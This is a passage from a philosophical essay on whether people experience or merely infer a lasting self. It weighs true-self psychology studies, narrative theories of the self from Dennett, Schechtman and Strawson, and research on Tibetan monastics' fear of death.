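Prosser also thinks that people believe time passes partly because they seem to themselves to endure. In the first experiment, 62% of participants thought that time passes in our universe. People who chose the enduring universe were no more likely than the others to think so, whether they were choosing what they believed or how things seemed to them. Prosser could reply that *everyone* has the experience of enduring but some people describe it badly, so their answers wouldn't line up with their beliefs about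 time. This reply would save the theory only if many people misdescribe their own experience.

### An unchanging core

Hume thought that people believe in a self that never changes, not just one that endures. The evidence that people believe in an unchanging self is better than the survey's evidence that they believe in an enduring one. Collier cites Troll and Skaff's 1990s interviews with 150 people aged 85 or older. Nearly three quarters said that their core or true self had stayed the same throughout their lives, though many thought that their personality and behaviour had varied. A woman of 103 said, "My core has stayed the same. Everything else has changed."

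She may have meant that some single thing inside her had lasted for a century. Or she may have meant that she still cared about the same people and laughed at the same jokes, which is a claim about similarity and could well be true. The interviewers' question allows both answers, and people rarely need to choose between them in ordinary life.

In another study that Collier cites, people imagined their lives thirty years from now, or having been born in a different period of history. In both cases they expected their core self to be the same. Nobody has experienced being born in another century, so people are evidently willing to attribute a constant core to themselves even where they couldn't have remembered or felt one.

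Most research on this belief uses stories about other people. In a 2014 study by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, participants read about Al, who used to be a "deadbeat" father and is now a caring one. They then said whether the change came from his "true self", explained as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being, or from his "surface self", the things he had learned from society. Participants attributed changes for the better, like Al's, to the true self more often than changes for the worse, such as a father who stops caring.

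Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. They left out names and genders, writing "someone" instead of "Al". On a scale of effect size from 0 (no effect) to 1, the difference between good and bad changes fell from 0.39 to 0.20, which is still large. Liberals tended to see the true self in changes that fitted liberal values, and conservatives in changes that fitted conservative ones. This effect grew from 0.04 to 0.35.

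*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes an earlier example of this political effect. Participants read about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it. Both groups read the same story, so they can't both have been detecting a core described in it. They seem to have inferred his core from what they themselves approve of.

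Even people who distrust others tend to see a change for the better as truer to someone's deepest self than a change for the worse. De Freitas and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much American participants trusted others. The most distrustful expected people who had reformed to go back to behaving badly. But when asked how true someone's new behaviour was to the deepest part of him, they gave an average of 5.9 out of 9 after a change for the better and 4.1 after a change for the worse.

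People think in a similar way about some things that have no experiences. In one experiment that De Freitas and colleagues mention, participants who read about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others tended to think the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. Other participants did much the same with bands, universities and scientific papers. Psychologists use the term *psychological essentialism* for the general tendency to suppose that a thing has a hidden nature that makes it what it is. According to Collier, children as young as four do this.

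This research supports the view that people infer a lasting self, because it identifies a habit of thought that produces belief in unchanging cores without any experience of one. People attribute such cores to nations and to Al, a character in the vignettes, without feeling what it is like to be either. Greene and Sullivan quote some of the researchers as saying, more bluntly, that the true self "is posited rather than observed". That goes a little too far for one's own case. None of these vignettes is about the participant, and showing that people posit cores in others doesn't show that they feel none in themselves.

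The "true self" in these studies also differs somewhat from the self that Hume and the Buddhists deny. Participants chose which of a man's traits, such as his kindness or his prejudice, were most deeply his. They could do this without supposing that he contains a separate thing that has his experiences. A sceptic about selves can believe that a human being has lasting traits, such as lifelong kindness.

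### How far the belief varies

If everyone's experience presented an unchanging self, one might expect people everywhere to believe in one. Collier reads the evidence as showing large cultural differences. He says that people in Colombia and Singapore were forty per cent less likely than Americans to explain changes by appealing to a true self. He cites De Freitas and colleagues, who presented vignettes to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia.

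The figures in that study are less dramatic. Each participant read descriptions of four changes for the better. On average, Americans attributed 2.5 of the four to the true self, Russians 2.2, Singaporeans 1.8 and Colombians 1.7. Colombians and Singaporeans were roughly 30% less likely than Americans to do so. The gap between good and bad changes, the study's main comparison, was about the same in all four countries.

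The researchers chose the countries because Americans tend to describe themselves by private traits, and people in the other three more by their relationships. But the Russians, who described themselves by their relationships more than any other group did, came closest to the Americans on this question. The samples also differed in age and background, since the Americans were online workers with an average age of 36, whereas the others came from universities and averaged between 21 and 25.

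In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of this research, one contributor wrote that many anthropologists find the contrast between "independent" and "interdependent" cultures too vague to be worth discussing. Nina Strohminger, one of the psychologists who study the true self, replied that she was claiming only that the idea had turned up in several quite different cultures. That limited claim seems about right, because evidence from four countries, three of them represented by students, can't show that a belief is universal.

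Answers differ more sharply when researchers ask people directly about a constant core. Collier describes a study in which Shaun Nichols and his colleagues asked 520 people in the United States and Tibet to rate two statements. One was that "some essential core" that is your self stays exactly the same throughout your life, and the other was that your core self will be exactly the same in a year. On average the Americans agreed, and the Tibetans who were not monks tended to disagree. Tibetans grow up with Buddhist teaching, which may have changed what they believe or only taught them which answer is considered correct.

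In Canada, Michael Chandler and his colleagues told young people stories about characters who change profoundly, such as Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* and Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. They asked whether each character was still the same person at the end, and why, and then asked the young people the same about themselves. According to Collier, a large majority of those from the cultural mainstream appealed to something inside that had stayed the same. Fewer than 20% of those from First Nations, who are among Canada's Indigenous peoples, did so. More than 80% of the First Nations group instead told a story that led from the earlier person to the later one.

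Both groups typically thought that they had remained one and the same person. So people can be confident that they have persisted even if they don't believe in an unchanging core. This is a problem for Hume's view that we believe in our own identity because we mistakenly believe in something unchanging. The First Nations participants don't seem to make that mistake, and their account is close to Vasubandhu's explanation of memory as the result of a chain of causes.

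The findings are less of a problem for those who think experience presents an enduring self. Chandler asked *why* someone is still the same, which calls for a theory, and people with the same experience could explain it using whatever theories they grew up with. But if the experience were as plain as the look of two unequal lines, we would expect some of them to answer that they could simply feel it. Collier reports only two kinds of answer, about cores and about stories.

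Collier reports that 80% of young adult participants from First Nations groups with high suicide rates had no way to explain how they had persisted. Chandler and his colleagues think that losing such an explanation cuts people off from their own future. This may contribute to the suicides, but colonization destroyed these communities' oral traditions and harmed them in many other ways, so it's hard to know how much losing the explanation matters.

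### Three views of life as a story

Philosophers disagree about whether a self could be nothing more than a story. In a 1992 essay, *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Daniel Dennett compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity, the point at which we can treat all the chair's weight as acting. Nobody will find this point by taking the chair apart, because it isn't made of anything, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thinks that people constantly talk about themselves, and that they and their listeners make sense of this talk by treating a single "I" as both its source and its subject.

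Dennett imagines a machine that writes a novel whose narrator is called Gilbert. The machine isn't conscious, and Gilbert isn't one of its parts. The machine sits inside a robot, and whatever happens to the robot soon happens to Gilbert in the novel. If someone locks the robot in a cupboard, Gilbert complains of being locked in. It would be natural to treat Gilbert as the robot's self, though nobody has added anything to the machinery. Dennett thinks looking for a self in the brain is as misguided as looking for Gilbert in the machine.

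A point in a story can't have a toothache, so Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity leaves out whoever does, though that can be the human being. It is harder to say whether he has described an illusion. Engineers who use centres of gravity aren't under one, and they would be mistaken only if they expected to find a small heavy object in the middle of the chair. On this account, people are wrong about the self only when they take the "I" of their stories for an inner thing, which would be a false belief rather than a false appearance.

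In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman separates the question of whether someone is numerically the same person as before from the question of which actions, experiences and traits are truly theirs. She answers the second by arguing that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. They needn't tell these stories aloud. A woman who attributes today's headache to last night's party, and worries about tomorrow's meeting because of the headache, is already understanding her life this way.

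Schechtman sets two limits on such a story. The person must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must fit the basic facts. A man who sincerely narrates his life as Napoleon's doesn't become Napoleon. But to check a story against the facts, we must be able to tell, independently of the story, who was where and did what. So her view assumes a human being who lasts and adds an account of what makes that human being a person with a life of her own, but it doesn't support the idea of a separate self that endures.

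Strawson thinks views like Schechtman's generalize from one kind of temperament. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he divides people into *Diachronics*, who naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the remote past and will exist in the remote future, and *Episodics*, who don't. He counts himself as an Episodic. He knows he has a past, and can remember falling out of a boat, but he says this memory carries no feeling that the self he now takes himself to be was there. He also has no sense of his life as a story, and thinks people can live perfectly well without one.

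If that report is accurate, a memory can have the original point of view, and even the original bodily sensations, without presenting the person remembering as having been there. The woman who pictures her birthday candles from table height might therefore have exactly the same kind of memories as Strawson and differ from him only in what she is ready to say about them. Or her memories might contain something missing from his, as it was missing from R.B.'s for a time.

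Schechtman later weakened her claim in response to Strawson. To be a person, she said, you need only accept that the past has consequences for you, such as debts to pay and promises to keep. An Episodic can accept this without caring about their past from the inside or seeing it as part of their present self.

Collier thinks psychology has confirmed Strawson's claim that people differ, but not his claim that Episodics are as happy as anyone else. In American samples, people who believe in a constant true self report more satisfaction with life. People whose life stories move from suffering to something better also report more happiness, and those whose stories move from something good to suffering are more often depressed. This evidence doesn't establish either of Collier's conclusions, because the studies compare beliefs and stories, whereas Strawson was writing about whether people feel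 that they were there in the past. Happier people may also find it easier to tell hopeful stories.

### Whether anyone feels the story

Collier reports that a three-year-old asked about recent events will probably list them, and that people usually become able to turn their lives into a story only in adolescence. At ten, the girl at the party may not have had a life story, but she presumably took it for granted that she was the baby in the family photographs. If so, a sense of having lasted doesn't depend on having a story, though a story may strengthen it later.

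Some of the connections that make a life story coherent couldn't have been part of the experiences it describes, because they depend on what happened afterwards. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, since nobody knew how long it would last. Similarly, a woman can describe her tenth birthday as belonging to the year she became a writer, but she couldn't have felt this at the time.

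People also seem to add connections to their life stories when their lives are disrupted. When adolescents talk about sudden changes, such as the end of a friendship, they often supply links that make the change intelligible, and Collier says that the more change people see in their lives, the more links their stories contain. Habermas and Köber (2015), in *Autobiographical Reasoning in Life Narratives Buffers the Effect of Biographical Disruptions*, argue that making such links protects people's sense of being continuous with their past selves. The greater number of links in stories about change suggests that people do more than report a unity they already feel, since otherwise those with the smoothest lives should have the most unity to report.

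A story can also change how an experience feels, so narrative unity isn't only something told. Remembering the birthday cake may give the woman a pang now because she knows it was her last in the old house, and the pang is as real as the taste of the cake was. On a small scale, experience may also have something like a plot, as when the girl takes a breath and everyone waits for her to blow. But the woman's pang lasts only a moment. She feels it because she understands forty years as a story, and it doesn't follow that she feels the forty years or one self running through them.

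The story also probably doesn't need such a self. A film about the woman's life would probably use one actor for the girl and another for the adult. Viewers would easily follow a single character, even though neither actor appears in both the party scene and the last one. They need some way of knowing that the two actors are playing the same person, and a name or a familiar armchair is often enough.

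A woman telling her life story can be wrong about whether she was at a party, unlike a screenwriter inventing a scene, because she is describing a life someone actually lived. She is right if the human being who was at the party is the one now telling the story. That human being can be the main character throughout, whether she endures (is wholly present at each moment) or perdures (has different parts at different times). If the woman adds that an inner self was also wholly present throughout and unchanged by events, she could remove that self from the story without changing any of the events.

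## Whether the appearance remains when the belief is given up

Suppose the woman of fifty reads Hume and Parfit, becomes convinced that no inner self was at her tenth birthday party, and then remembers the candles again. If a lasting self still seems to be there in the memory, Struhl would treat this as a sign of a phenomenal illusion, because the Kanizsa square also keeps appearing to people who know it isn't there. If a lasting self no longer seems to be there, the earlier appearance was presumably only a belief.

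### A train at the station

This test assumes that learning the truth never changes how a perceptual illusion looks, but Siderits gives a counterexample. You are sitting in a stationary train beside another stationary train, and the other one seems to pull out. A moment later you feel that your own train is moving, and the other train no longer looks as if it is. The false motion seemed to be something you saw, yet it disappeared when you learned the truth.

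If Siderits is right, an appearance can vanish along with the belief in it. The monk Khemaka, who lost his sense of "I am" while explaining it, is then no problem for people who call the self a phenomenal illusion. But the train example doesn't clearly support Siderits, because the feeling of movement that corrects you is new sensory evidence as well as new knowledge. If another passenger had told you the truth before you felt anything, the other train might still have looked as if it was leaving. Meditation may be more like the feeling of movement and argument more like the passenger's remark, which would explain why Struhl expects so much more from meditation.

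The test is even weaker in the other direction, because a sense of self that survives argument could be what Struhl calls a cognitive illusion, a stubborn false belief. He also concedes that the square is harder to dispel than the sense of self. Mindfulness meditation can suspend his sense of self for a time, but he can't make the square disappear while he looks at the whole figure.

### Jealousy over a mango

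Siderits explains the persistence of the I-sense without appealing to a false appearance. Suppose another shopper has just bought the mango you wanted and is eating it with delight, and you feel jealous. Siderits thinks your jealousy presupposes that your pleasure is worth more than hers, and therefore that something makes certain experiences *yours*. You can feel jealous even if you know this is false. Each episode makes you a little more prone to jealousy and so strengthens the I-sense, which he regards as a bundle of such habits of thought and feeling.

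He may be reading too much into jealousy. A dog growls when another dog takes its bone, and it would be strange to say the dog has a view about what makes pleasures its own. If jealousy requires only wanting the mango and resenting whoever has it, then part of what outlasts belief in a self was never about a self. That would still support Siderits's main point, that what remains need not be an appearance.

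Habits and appearances might differ in when they occur. A habit of self-concern should get stronger when someone insults you and weaken when you are absorbed in a game, whereas the Kanizsa square looks the same whether you are calm or furious. The sense of self seems to vary as the habit does. This only suggests that it is a habit, because an appearance that emotions helped to produce would also come and go with them.

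### Stage fright

*Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism* (Albahari 2014) describes an imaginary philosopher called Mary Analogue, who has complete theoretical knowledge that there is no self. She gets up to lecture on the subject, sees a hall full of famous philosophers, and begins to tremble. On Albahari's account, Mary has two contradictory beliefs. Her *reflective* belief, which she would endorse if asked, is that there is no self. Her *action-based* belief, which shows in her emotions and behaviour, is that she is a self. Similarly, someone with a phobia of feathers can know that feathers are harmless and still fear them.

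Albahari contrasts this with the Müller-Lyer lines, where measuring corrects your behaviour as well as your opinion. If you then had to cut two sticks to match the lines, you would cut them to the same length. Argument has changed Mary's opinion, but her emotions and behaviour go on as before. So the responses that people usually cite as persisting in the case of the self (fear, pride, concern for one's own future) are the kind that don't persist with the lines. Mary's trembling doesn't show whether a false appearance persists too.

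Albahari thinks that an appearance of a self does remain when the belief is given up. Because she thinks nobody can observe the supposed self directly, she has to infer much of what the sense of self contains from how people feel and act. In one of her examples, Mary is afraid because she will have to give a talk. Albahari argues that this fear shows Mary takes the future speaker to be numerically the same person as the one who is anxious now. Mary probably does, but she is right, because the human being who is waiting to speak is the one who will speak. Her fear shows that she expects to be there, which she can do without expecting an inner self to be there.

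### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

If habits like these can survive a change of belief, people who sincerely deny that they have a self might still fear for it. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, instead predicted that Buddhists, and especially monastics, would fear death less than other people and be more generous.

The researchers questioned Tibetans training at two monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer. Participants rated the two statements about a core self that Collier reports. They also said how much they were frightened by various thoughts about dying in a year's time, including "the loss and destruction of the self".

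For the question about generosity, participants imagined having six months to live. They could take a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

| | Belief in a core self (1 to 7) | Fear of losing the self (1 to 7) | Always kept the medicine |
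|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.1 | 3.0 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 3.0 | 3.6 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Americans | 5.5 | 3.1 (Christian), 3.3 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal | 1.5 | 2.2 | not reported |

The monastics denied a core self almost as firmly as the scholars recommended, yet they feared losing the self far more than any other group did. Nearly three quarters of them kept the medicine even when it would have given the stranger more than five extra years of life. Their overall fear of death was no higher than that of most other groups, so the excess fear was specific to losing the self. Disbelief in an afterlife doesn't explain the result either, since they believed in one as much as the others did.

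The fear scores call for some caution because the scale ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", the reverse of the scale for the core-self statements. The researchers flipped the answers afterwards, so if the monastics had misread the scale, their real average would be about 2.3, close to the scholars' ideal. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did, and they also appeared unusually self-concerned in the medicine task, which used no such scale. But no lay Buddhists did that task, so it can't separate the effect of denying a self from the effects of being Tibetan or living in a monastery. Outside the monasteries, belief in a core self had little to do with fear, as lay Tibetans and Americans differed in that belief but were about equally afraid.

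It is also unclear how deeply the monastics held the doctrine. Ninety-five per cent of them ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a thought that helps them cope with death. But so did 67% of the Hindus, whose religion teaches that an unchanging self survives death, so ticking this box is a poor sign of conviction. The monastics also rated how similar their personality, values and goals would be in the future, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They all answered 0 for five years ahead, and their average across the ratings for a week and a year ahead was about 9. Someone training in a monastery presumably expects to have much the same values next week. Buddhists who deny that anything stays identical from week to week can still accept that it stays similar, so these answers look more like loyalty to a teaching about impermanence than like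 forecasts.

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics hadn't absorbed the doctrine deeply enough. They think remembering past experiences and imagining future ones gives even monastics a strong sense of identity within this life. The doctrine may weaken only the belief that the self continues into the next life, and death would then threaten the only kind of self the monastics still have any confidence in. As support, Nichols and colleagues quote the Tibetan classic *The Life of Milarepa*, whose narrator returns home, finds his mother's bones in a heap of rags and is overcome with grief. They think he couldn't have suppressed the sense that this had happened to *him*.

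That may be so, but it did happen to the human being who found the bones. Struhl's similar argument from the Dalai Lama's autobiographies has the same weakness. A writer can use "I" to mean a human being with a past, and grieve over that past, without any inner self appearing to him.

The study therefore gives good evidence that denying a self needn't make people less afraid or more generous, but little evidence about whether the appearance of a self remains. The researchers measured fear and choices, which Siderits and Albahari would expect to persist even in people persuaded by argument that there is no self. They didn't ask what the monastics' memories were like.

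Other research suggests that beliefs about the future self can affect behaviour. Nichols and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols, in which people who expected to change more gave more to charity, including when the experimenters had influenced that expectation. In a 2011 paper, Bartels and Oleg Urminsky linked the expectation of change to impatience. People who felt less connected to their future selves were less willing to wait for a larger reward. But both papers concern how much a person's character will change. You can expect to become very different and still assume that one self will persist through the changes, so an experimenter could alter how much people expect to change without altering their belief in a persisting self.

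### People with more practice

None of the people Nichols and colleagues studied were long-term meditators, but Buddhist philosophers expect only prolonged meditation, not argument, to dislodge the innate sense of self. Jay Garfield, who co-wrote the study, calls this illusion "deep and irresistible" in *What Does No-Self Really Mean?* (2020), but also says that removing it is an important goal of practice. These claims are consistent if argument cannot remove the illusion but practice can.

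Collier therefore goes too far in citing the monastics as evidence that belief in a lasting self is as involuntary as breathing and resists "spiritual exercises" as well as philosophy. The monastics had accepted a doctrine, but they hadn't done the exercises for long enough to test that claim.

Albahari cites some research on experienced meditators. In a 2008 review, Richard Davidson and Antoine Lutz reported that emotional sounds activated the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, less in expert meditators than in novices, and less still in experts with more hours of practice. Some of the experts averaged 44,000 hours, roughly three hours a day for forty years. This fits the view that meditation weakens emotional habits, though calmer people may also be more likely to keep meditating. The finding doesn't show that the meditators had stopped experiencing themselves as a lasting self.

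The neurologist Antonio Damasio doubts that anyone could lose the sense of self and still function. His examples include patients who lost it during certain seizures and couldn't look after themselves. Albahari answers that their brain disorders may have been what disabled them, and that they were abnormally inattentive, unlike practised meditators, who are unusually attentive. Her reply leaves open the possibility that someone could lose the sense of self and still function, but it doesn't show that anyone has permanently lost it.

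### Out of the glass tunnel

Parfit reports in *Reasons and Persons* that a change of belief did affect him. When he believed in a further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and he found himself "in the open air". Other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and his death, and more about the lives of others.

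However, Parfit doubted that he would ever lose the old belief completely. Someone at the top window of a skyscraper can know that she is safe and still be afraid. He expected to feel a similar irrational fear if he were about to press a button that would destroy his body and create a replica elsewhere. Argument seems to have changed some of his attitudes but not others, which is easier to explain if the sense of self is a collection of habits than if it is a single appearance. His relief may itself have been partly self-concern. Siderits similarly suspects that the wish to live for others often includes a wish to give one's own life a larger meaning.

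Hume, however, wrote that after we correct the mistake about identity, "we cannot long sustain our philosophy" and soon slip back into the mistake. This relapse isn't evidence of a persistent illusion, though people sometimes cite it that way, because in a persistent illusion the appearance continues *while* someone disbelieves it. Hume describes a disbelief that doesn't last. By contrast, people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal don't go back to believing they are unequal after looking away for an hour.

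Velleman doubts that argument alone could free anyone of the belief, and he comes closer to describing a lasting appearance. But he reports a strong inclination to *think* of himself as the boy at the party, which could be a habit rather than an appearance.

### Telling a habit from an appearance

The most informative reports would come from someone who had lost both the belief in a self and the emotional habits that go with it. Struhl expects that the appearance would keep returning to such a person but that they would no longer care about it, as someone can play Monopoly without caring who wins. Siderits thinks the appearance would not return once the habits had gone. If such a person said that their memories still seemed to contain a lasting self, although they neither believed in it nor felt protective of it, their report would be better evidence of a phenomenal illusion than any amount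 of fear in people who have only changed their theory.

Researchers would have trouble finding her and more trouble interpreting her answer, because years of Buddhist training would have taught her what she ought to find. The monastics' answers show how closely people can follow a doctrine when they describe themselves. She could also misdescribe her experience, like anyone else.

Until someone solves these problems, persistence can show that belief in a lasting self isn't an ordinary opinion that people drop when they hear a good argument, but it can't show why. The woman of fifty gave up her belief that the party was on a Saturday as soon as she saw the calendar, but after reading Hume and Parfit she will probably still think "That was me" when she remembers the candles. She may think so because of a false appearance, because of a habit of forty years, or because it is true of the human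 being who was there.
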